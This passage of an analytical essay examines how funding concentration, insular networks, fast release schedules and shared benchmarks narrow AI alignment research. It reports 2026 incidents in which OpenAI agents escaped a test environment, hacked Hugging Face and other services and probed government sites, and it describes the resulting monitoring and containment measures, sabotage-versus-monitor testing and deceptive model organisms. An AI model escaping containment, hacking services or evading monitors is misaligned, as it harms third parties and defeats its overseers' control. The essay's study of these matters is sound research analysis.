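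The dataset is wrong about interpretability. It lists only about $1 million in grants, and its compiler concludes that scientific attention to the subject is about 37 times greater than the money would predict. Funders' own databases show much more funding. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $2,642,273 over four years for interpretability researcher Nora Belrose and a team at Eleuther AI. David Bau's group at Northeastern University received an earlier grant of $562,128 and another of $1,095,017, which is recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024). *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* (2024), a grant record from the foundation Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main donor, lists a further $737,000.

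Those four grants total just over $5 million, nearly five times the dataset's figure, and all came through one funder. The total excludes the $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to Timaeus, which studies how training shapes a network's structure and which McAleese classes as an interpretability group. Grants also exclude company salaries and investment. The dataset lists venture capital separately, including $50 million raised by the interpretability start-up Goodfire. In *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026), Schmidt Sciences offers new grants of between $300,000 and $1 million per project, so two or three awards could exceed the dataset's figure for grants.

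The error also casts doubt on the dataset's other comparisons between research directions, since its compiler used the same method for all of them. The totals by funder are more reliable, because a missing grant matters less in a large sum, but they can still give a wrong picture of current funding.

### How far the field depends on one funder

Recent funding for AI safety appears to depend more on a single donor than the dataset suggests. The dataset's itemised grants have an effective number of funders of 6.7, calculated in the same way as for approaches, but they cover more than a decade. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed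 $352 million, which is more than all the government money in the dataset.

Other philanthropic funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, recommended about $34 million in 2025, 86 per cent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025). Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million that year, but this includes funding for work on nuclear and biological risks. Manifund lets individual experts make small grants, and its *Where regrantors give* shows about $2 million for the 2025 cycle.

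Even if all of Longview's money had gone to AI, Coefficient Giving would have supplied about 81 per cent of the total from these four, and the effective number of funders would be 1.5. The calculation is crude, though its flaws are unlikely to change the ranking. It leaves out governments, companies and several foundations, and Coefficient Giving's total includes training programmes and security work as well as research. Funders also give to one another's projects, so some dollars are counted twice. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running overview of donors, acknowledges this problem in its own tables.

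Large organisations can still draw on several sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research non-profit's backers. Coefficient Giving is also becoming less dependent on Good Ventures. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million across all causes. But the same staff still advise on where much of that money goes, so more donors do not necessarily mean more independent judgements about research.

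A dominant funder can still back a wide range of work. In 2025, Coefficient Giving called for technical proposals in 21 research areas. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, on anything from credits for running models to seed money for new research organisations. But it drew up the list of areas with its own technical advisers, so the range depended on what one group of people thought worth including.

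There is also some evidence that Open Philanthropy's grants were concentrated in one kind of work. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites a LessWrong analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy recorded for 2024. The analysis found that 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarking. This evidence is second-hand and covers one year, and the $28 million is a fraction of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for its wider portfolio. If the analysis is right, evaluations and benchmarking received about $19 million in the year before the broader call.

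Small approaches do not necessarily lack independent funders. The learning-theoretic agenda has three FTEs, and Arb Research lists four funders for it: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. A shortage of people able or willing to do the mathematics could explain its size better than a shortage of donors. Brain-like AGI safety, by contrast, has one listed funder, the Astera Institute, and would struggle if Astera withdrew its support. Some programmes now aim specifically to widen the field, but they too need to find researchers to fund.

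### The insularity argument

Criticism of funders is part of a broader complaint about who does alignment research and whom they listen to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field grew up largely outside universities, in companies and non-profits, and built its own system for training, funding and publishing. Many of its members live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, share offices and friends, and move between the same employers and grantmakers. The article argues that in these conditions groupthink can pass for truth and research gathers in a few clusters.

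The field is hard to enter from outside. Members of the AI Alignment Forum need the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, who was hiring for the agent foundations group Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has described researchers who see no reason to publish at academic conferences because everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

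Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a network step by step, is Transformer's main example. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and traced it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also cites *Lessons from a Chimp*, in which Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. They point out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon.

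These are good reasons to worry about shared mistakes, but they don't measure how narrow the field is. Google DeepMind also pulled back from some of the interpretability work that the article uses as an example, in the same week the article appeared. Groupthink would presumably have made that harder. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which if anything makes its criticism of the funding circle more credible.

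Research has only partly left the universities. About 131 of McAleese's 604 FTEs, or 22 per cent, are in university groups. They include everyone listed under reinforcement-learning safety, which tries to make systems that learn from rewards behave well even when the rewards are badly chosen. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, more than two for every FTE on McAleese's list. Many of their authors must be missing from the list, probably because they are academics who work on safety without belonging to an organisation known for it. The insularity argument therefore applies better to the group that funders and forum readers recognise as the field than to everyone who publishes on the subject.

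Speed is part of Transformer's explanation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Non-profits and forums let researchers respond to a model while people are still using it. But Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may skip formal papers because they feel there is no time to write them. That reason would apply even if companies released a new model only once a year.

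## Company research under fast release schedules

The time pressure that Hobbhahn and Hilton describe should be strongest inside the companies that set the release dates. A launch could change what their safety researchers work on by leaving little time for tests, favouring methods that already suit the model about to ship, pulling people off slower projects, and rewarding research that also improves the product. Companies publish little about how they make these choices, and some of these effects are much better supported than others.

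### From release date to research project

The most direct evidence concerns testing time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models for serious risks, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One of those earlier testers said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because automation speeds up existing tests, but an unexpected ability may take weeks of open-ended probing to find. A short window therefore favours evaluations that a team can rerun on each new model with few changes.

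OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous abilities. On 18 August, many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later, which left little time to finish any of those jobs before launch. The dates don't show how many of the jobs had resumed by then or how much testing Astra had in total.

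A release schedule also favors methods that work on the current model. RLHF does, while debate may need years of further research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected companies to concentrate on techniques like RLHF because the benefits come sooner and are more certain.

Publication habits may also favour studies of current models over theory. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the roughly 60-page reports that accompany new models. Such a report is a natural place for a study of the model being launched, but not for a theorem about idealised agents. However, system cards may only collect work that researchers would have done anyway.

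The evidence that launches draw staff away from slower projects is weaker. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that companies have tied their research teams more closely to product teams. It also suggests that Google DeepMind publishes less partly because it has changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini. Arb Research describes safety at Meta as "integrated into" capabilities research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026.

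A safety researcher who reports to a head of research may have to drop a project for a launch, but may also get earlier access to models and more influence over how the company trains them. Outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart how people spent their time, and they rarely see the project lists from before and after a launch that would help show it.

### What OpenAI did during its training pauses

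In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its training for safety reasons. If the release schedule keeps company research narrow, a break in the schedule might widen it, so the pauses offer a rough test.

The first followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued. Liu Xiaojie (2026) wrote in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that chief executive Sam Altman still expected new models soon and thought the delay would affect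 later ones.

OpenAI used the time mainly to strengthen containment and monitoring. Engineers isolated risky jobs from the internet and from one another, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

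OpenAI applied its "core alignment techniques" at more stages of training. It worked on improving reward models (the networks that score answers in RLHF), training models to be honest about their actions, and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in their graders. All of this extends OpenAI's existing methods. The company promised more alignment research but did not announce any new direction.

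This is only slight evidence against the idea that researchers would turn to other approaches if they had more time, because two weeks is too short to start a research programme and a company that has just lost control of its models will naturally fix the nearest problems first. The pause also interrupted alignment research. OpenAI had stopped its frontier models from running on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then had to clear each type of job separately. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, but admitted to "great cost and delays" in frontier research generally.

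The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the cause was a research model that had gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that it was the company's second pause in three months.

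Neither pause visibly slowed the releases. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Because researchers never had a slower schedule, the pauses are weak evidence of what they would do with one. Liu also reported that some online commentators suspected companies might use safety as cover for a disappointing training run, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

The new rules could have more lasting effects on research. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a requirement creates demand for anything that can serve as evidence. Evaluations and monitoring already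 can, and interpretability might. A mathematical guarantee would be more valuable than any of them, but a team that needs approval for next month's run can't wait for one.

### What the companies published from 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues' study gives the most detailed picture of company research before these events. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, or whose first author listed an affiliation with one of the three. They kept 80 papers relevant to "safe AI development", which they defined as building systems unlikely to cause large accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They assigned each paper to one category and predicted how the companies' interest would change over the next few years.

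| Category | Papers | Expected change in company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little new incentive |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some increase |
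| Model organisms | 1 | Little new incentive |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little new incentive |
| Control | 0 | Some increase |

Human feedback made up 39 per cent of the papers and interpretability 24 per cent. The table has 11 categories, but the effective number of approaches is 4.2. As with the conference papers, this figure depends on how the categories are drawn. "Enhancing human feedback" includes both RLHF and debate, which is much more speculative. If half of the 31 papers in that category were about debate and other long-term ideas, and these were counted as a separate category, the effective number would rise to 6.1.

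The total also doesn't show how companies differ. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of the interpretability papers to Anthropic and suggest that its values and history may explain this better than any industry-wide incentive. If so, one company's unusual preference made the combined portfolio more varied.

Unpublished work is a bigger problem for the count. Companies have good reason to keep some robustness research secret, since a paper on defending a model may help people attack it. They may also withhold research that makes models both safer and more capable, because it may be commercially valuable. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered how reputation, regulation and usefulness might motivate a company to pursue each category of research, whether or not it published the results.

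Companies that care about their reputation have reason to favour work that customers or recruits notice. Microsoft suffered bad publicity when the first version of its Bing chatbot threatened users, so companies have an obvious reason to work on robustness. Customers are unlikely to notice progress in interpretability, but it can help a company hire good researchers. Work on model organisms could hurt a company's reputation, because it would publicise that the company had built a deceptive model on purpose.

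Regulation can encourage or discourage companies from pursuing a particular research approach. Safety evaluations help companies meet legal requirements, and companies that design the tests can fit them to their own procedures or make them easy to pass. Interpretability could help a company comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, but progress in it might also encourage governments to introduce such rules. Research on model organisms also carries a legal risk, since a company that has demonstrated a danger may find it harder to deny negligence later.

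Commercial usefulness explains the largest category of research best. RLHF began as a safety technique, but it also made language models much better at following requests, which made them easier to sell. Research on power-seeking conflicts with commercial goals, because businesses want agents that can make long plans and pursue them persistently, and those same tendencies worry safety researchers. Safety by design offers the least commercial return, because it would mean replacing the kind of AI that companies already know how to build.

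Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, though all three companies were founded partly out of concern about AI risk. The analysis is also limited evidence about the effects of speed, because a company that released one model every five years would still want a good reputation, fewer legal problems and a useful product. Speed matters mainly when a benefit takes a long time to arrive. A technique that needs three years of work might be ready for the next model under a slow schedule. Under a fast one, it would miss a dozen or more releases, and rivals would have gained from quicker methods in the meantime.

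### How the forecast has turned out

Delaney and colleagues doubted that companies would become much more interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and warned that all three might progress slowly without outside support. Arb Research's 2025 review allows a partial check of these predictions. It lists each company's safety teams and publications from that year, though the lists are selective and don't cover 2026.

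The forecast looks wrong for model organisms. In 2025 Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* and had an Alignment Stress-Testing team under Evan Hubinger, who had led earlier work showing that models trained to deceive usually stay deceptive after safety training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, on models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, is the stronger counterexample because Delaney and colleagues had expected Anthropic to be a possible exception.

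One likely reason is that they underestimated how useful this research would be. A company that fine-tunes new models every few months needs to know whether a small flaw in the training data can spoil a model's behaviour in general. Model organisms also suit a fast schedule, since researchers can build one from an existing model and run the experiment quickly. The growth of this approach made the companies' research more varied, but it is still consistent with rapid iteration favouring quick, model-based work.

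The forecast has held so far for safety by design. None of the company publications that Arb Research lists proposes an alternative to deep learning. The closest is MONA, a Google DeepMind method that changes how a model is rewarded so that it doesn't learn to cheat over several steps, but MONA still trains ordinary neural networks. Some theoretical interest has survived at Google DeepMind, though it hasn't become a large programme. The company has a Causal Incentives Working Group, and the researchers Arb Research names there include Tom Everitt, whose earlier papers Delaney and colleagues had cited as examples of agent foundations.

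There is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about multi-agent safety. No title listed for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI refers to it. Meta's list includes *The Alignment Waltz*, on training agents to collaborate for safety, but Meta was not part of the 2024 study. Delaney and colleagues also warned that their count of zero was misleading because their search had missed relevant work by Google DeepMind, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents. A list of selected papers could miss such work too.

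The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion may have strengthened companies' incentive to address multi-agent risks. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect these risks partly because nobody would know whom to blame when several developers' systems interacted badly. But ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the intruders as "a swarm" of OpenAI's own agents, and when all the agents belong to one company, it is clear who is responsible.

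The predictions of growth were more accurate. Companies had published no papers on control by July 2024. By 2025 Google DeepMind had a team for loss of control, and Anthropic had a control team and had published SHADE-Arena, which tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Companies also did more work on honesty, including a Google DeepMind paper on the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors. Together with the growth in model organisms, this suggests that the companies' range of approaches widened after mid-2024. Nearly all the additions were new ways of studying or constraining language models, so whether they count as real variety depends on how approaches are categorized, which also decided the result for conference papers.

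### Corporate influence and the gaps it leaves

Company choices matter more if the rest of the field follows them. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) with six leading American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Their definition is broader than Delaney and colleagues' because it includes bias and the effects of AI products in use. To avoid counting joint papers more than once, they divided each paper and its citations among institutions in proportion to each institution's share of the authors.

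Counted this way, the universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies (3,578 to 1,527), but the companies' papers received more citations, about 120,000 compared with about 79,000. In safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. After controlling for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent.

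Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a paper influences what others study. Researchers cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's alignment papers partly because they describe the methods behind widely used chatbots. Still, a student choosing a topic is more likely to come across a company's approach than one that few people cite, so the companies' priorities probably spread.

Strauss and colleagues argue that those priorities favour alignment and testing before release over studies of models after release. Using keywords, they found that only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. Both groups neglected these subjects, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, although universities also lack the data on real users that companies hold. Keyword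 searches will also have missed papers that described the same problems in other words.

The breakdown by subject is more informative than the total. "Accuracy", which covers hallucinations and coding errors, accounts for 1.6 per cent of company papers and 0.8 per cent of university papers. For medicine the shares are 0.6 and 1.5 per cent, and for misinformation 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Compared with universities, companies devoted about twice the share of their papers to errors that make a product worse for its buyers, and about a third of the share to misinformation, where much of the harm falls on other people. The numbers are small (24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation), but the pattern fits Delaney and colleagues' usefulness incentive.

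Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises existential risk. That philosophy has no obvious connection with release schedules. Someone worried about AI takeover would concentrate on the model itself however fast companies released new ones, because they would expect the danger to come from there.

They also found signs that the amount of published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited reports that the company was withholding work for competitive reasons. If the company withheld work on some subjects more than others, the range of its published research could narrow while the research inside the company stayed the same.

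A more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covers publications up to the end of 2025. It used a language model to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index by title alone. Safety's share of the output rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean less safety research, since the company now also writes much more about its products. The study counts a short blog post and a long paper equally. It also doesn't divide safety into approaches, so it can't show how varied the work was.

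Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five large Western developers it covers. A small team responsible for every launch has little time for speculative projects, even if nobody forbids them.

### Superalignment and its successors

OpenAI's Superalignment team was the best-known attempt to protect long-term research inside a company. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. One of its projects used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons did in an older model, GPT-2.

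OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His account is some of the clearest first-hand testimony that product work displaced long-term safety research, though it comes from one side of a dispute. Leike complained about priorities and resources, which a slower schedule would not necessarily have changed.

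OpenAI lost a team with a long-term mandate when Superalignment ended, but the field kept the team's approach and many of its skills. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue AI-assisted safety research, and by 2025 he was leading a team there called Scalable Alignment. Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI, but listed an Alignment team, several groups under the heading Safety Systems, and the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.

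OpenAI reorganised again in 2026. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the Preparedness team at the end of July. The company denied this, Constantin (2026) wrote in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is largely over whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Because Preparedness mainly assessed risks, splitting it up would affect who has an overview of those risks more than the range of alignment approaches.

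In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni believed the real reason was that they had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. According to ABC News, Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored.

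Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither side attributed the firings to the release schedule. The firings could still affect which research gets done. The three researchers said the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, and people who fear for their jobs are less likely to argue that the company's main approach is mistaken.

### The case for working on frontier models

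Companies have a substantial argument for doing their safety research on their newest models. Anthropic argued in its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers can make little progress on them without access to such systems. OpenAI made a similar point in September 2026, citing "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft. If each generation of models behaves in new ways, research on an old model or an imaginary one may address the wrong problem.

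The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. OpenAI learned from it that its monitoring had been too narrow. The company had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, rather than every case in which a model could use tools. No theory of idealised agents could have identified that gap, because it came from one company's judgement about its own systems.

But philosophers and computer scientists had argued long before 2026 that a capable system might acquire resources or access as a means to almost any goal, without being told to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get information they needed for a task. Work on the frontier model showed where the safeguards failed, but the older arguments had given reasons to expect that kind of failure before any model was capable of it.

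Researchers could also have access to frontier models without a fast release schedule. A company could train a powerful model, study it for a year and then release it, and its researchers would still see any new behaviour. OpenAI did a limited version of this in August 2026, when it held back its largest training run and used smaller ones to study behaviour and test its safeguards. The companies' argument is a good reason for some alignment research to follow the newest models, but not for giving that research only a few months before the next model arrives.

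## Shared benchmarks and what they reward

A researcher who has only a few months with a model needs a quick way to show that a method works, and a benchmark provides one. HarmBench, for example, consists of harmful requests and a language model that judges the answers. Anyone who can query a chatbot can run HarmBench on it and compare the score with published ones.

Shared benchmarks make results easy to compare, which can gradually narrow a field. A reviewer with no time to assess an unfamiliar argument can still check whether a score improved, so papers with better scores become easier to publish. Researchers who need publications then move towards problems that the benchmark covers. They usually start from the method with the best current score, since improving it slightly is safer than trying a new idea that will probably do worse at first. The leading method's lead grows as it gains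 software, expertise and students, though its rivals may trail only because they suit the benchmark less well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an argument that a single dominant benchmark favours methods already suited to its quirks.

Approaches that produce no score are hard to judge. HarmBench can show that a defence halves the number of successful attacks, but nobody can run it on a mathematical account of what it would mean for an agent to accept correction. A funder comparing the two has a figure only for the defence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from outside safety: AI systems may still be bad at learning continually over long periods partly because researchers lack a strong benchmark for it. Slow progress could also explain the lack of a benchmark, because it is hard to write tests for problems that nobody understands well.

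Short testing windows like those reported at OpenAI make benchmarks more attractive. In Silva and Oduro's conference data, 94 per cent of safety papers rely on some kind of automated metric.

### Concentration in machine learning

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured part of this process in machine learning before modern chatbots arrived. It used data from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued papers by task (such as face recognition) and by dataset. The main analysis covered 133 tasks and 26,691 papers.

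They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = (n / (n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets that papers on a task use, xᵢ is the number of times they use dataset i, and x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. The Gini is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, a task with four datasets, used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, has a Gini of 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

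Researchers also used popular datasets for purposes their creators had not intended. Only 7.5 per cent of image generation papers reported tests on datasets designed for that task.

The trend was weaker for language tasks, which are the closest to today's alignment research, and its direction there depended on the statistical model. The Gini is also an imperfect measure of narrowing, because it rises when people create new datasets that few others use. If papers use four datasets 25 times each, the Gini is 0. Adding four new datasets with one use each raises the Gini to 0.53, although the effective number of datasets also rises slightly, from 4 to 4.3. Koch and colleagues found that researchers kept creating datasets that others seldom adopted, which may explain some of the measured rise in the Gini.

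In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and publication counts to argue that benchmarking helped turn AI into a research monoculture, a field in which nearly everyone uses the same methods and standards of success. In the 1980s, AI had many theories and no agreed way of telling which ones worked. DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted to know what its funding was producing, and in 1987 it began to hold contests in which the most accurate program won. The practice spread to other branches of AI.

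For a long time, researchers judged methods by other standards as well as accuracy. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, easily won a contest based on the image collection ImageNet. After that, researchers could raise their scores fairly reliably by using bigger networks and more data. Publications on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013, while output on the other methods stagnated. The alternatives lost ground mainly because the rest of the field grew, as happened with agent foundations at recent conferences.

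This history also shows that benchmarks don't produce a monoculture by themselves. Several families of methods competed on them for about 25 years. The range narrowed when deep learning could turn more computing power into better scores and large companies were willing to pay for that power. Koch and Peterson accept this, and *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as symbiotic because benchmarks rewarded the accuracy at which deep learning excelled, and deep learning was so opaque that people struggled to judge it in any other way. No one was releasing a new chatbot every few months at the time, so benchmarks can narrow a field without a fast release schedule.

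Later evidence about concentration is mixed. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) found that attention within AI research became much more unequal after 2017. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) studied 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 language models and argued that the field overuses outdated tests and overlooks better ones.

*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes almost the opposite problem among people who build AI models for satellite images and other geographical data. Their papers use such varied benchmarks that nobody can tell which model is best. Of 143 papers, 35 per cent used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, while the Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration, stayed roughly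 level after 2023.

None of these studies tests Koch and Peterson's causal claim. Doing so would require comparing similar fields with and without a dominant benchmark. Reviews such as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) endorse the argument but don't add such a comparison.

### What a safety score measures

If Koch and Peterson are right, benchmarks are most likely to narrow alignment research where developers can raise safety scores just by building bigger models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often they can.

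They first gathered the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it to give each model a single capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, where a higher safety score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means that both scores rank the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

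| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions for scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Long texts for scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
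| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Three attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability or the computing power used in training. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety.

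A high correlation means the score will probably rise as models improve, whether or not anyone works on safety. A company that reports a better TruthfulQA score for a larger model has therefore given little evidence of extra effort on honesty. Researchers who choose projects by such scores may end up doing ordinary capability research.

A correlation with capability doesn't make the property unimportant, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is still better. It also doesn't prove that capability caused the higher score, since developers with more computing power might also spend more on safety training. But Ren and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.70 for TruthfulQA among base models, which have not yet had chat training, and this makes the safety-training explanation less likely.

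A benchmark with a high correlation across models can still be useful for comparing methods on one model. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models because accuracy is part of the formula. It can still show which of two methods improves the match on a single model. Similarly, GPQA was designed to provide difficult questions for testing oversight methods, so the relevant result is how much a method helps a particular judge, rather than how many questions a model answers correctly alone.

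Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to forget such rules once a metric becomes popular. For example, Google DeepMind reported results from one part of a bias test as evidence of safety, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison with the part meant to measure bias.

A low correlation proves even less, because a test that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero. The sample is also small. If the 26 models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9, but a correlation of −0.3 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

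Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden triggers in a model) because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. Yet they conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing what to study and that empirical measurement should replace it. Their evidence is that plausible verbal arguments failed to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. This is a good reason to check claims about benchmarks, but it is little evidence against theories that no benchmark measures. Funders who followed the advice would favour approaches with scores over those without, which is how benchmarks are said to narrow a field.

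### Do newer tests still track capability?

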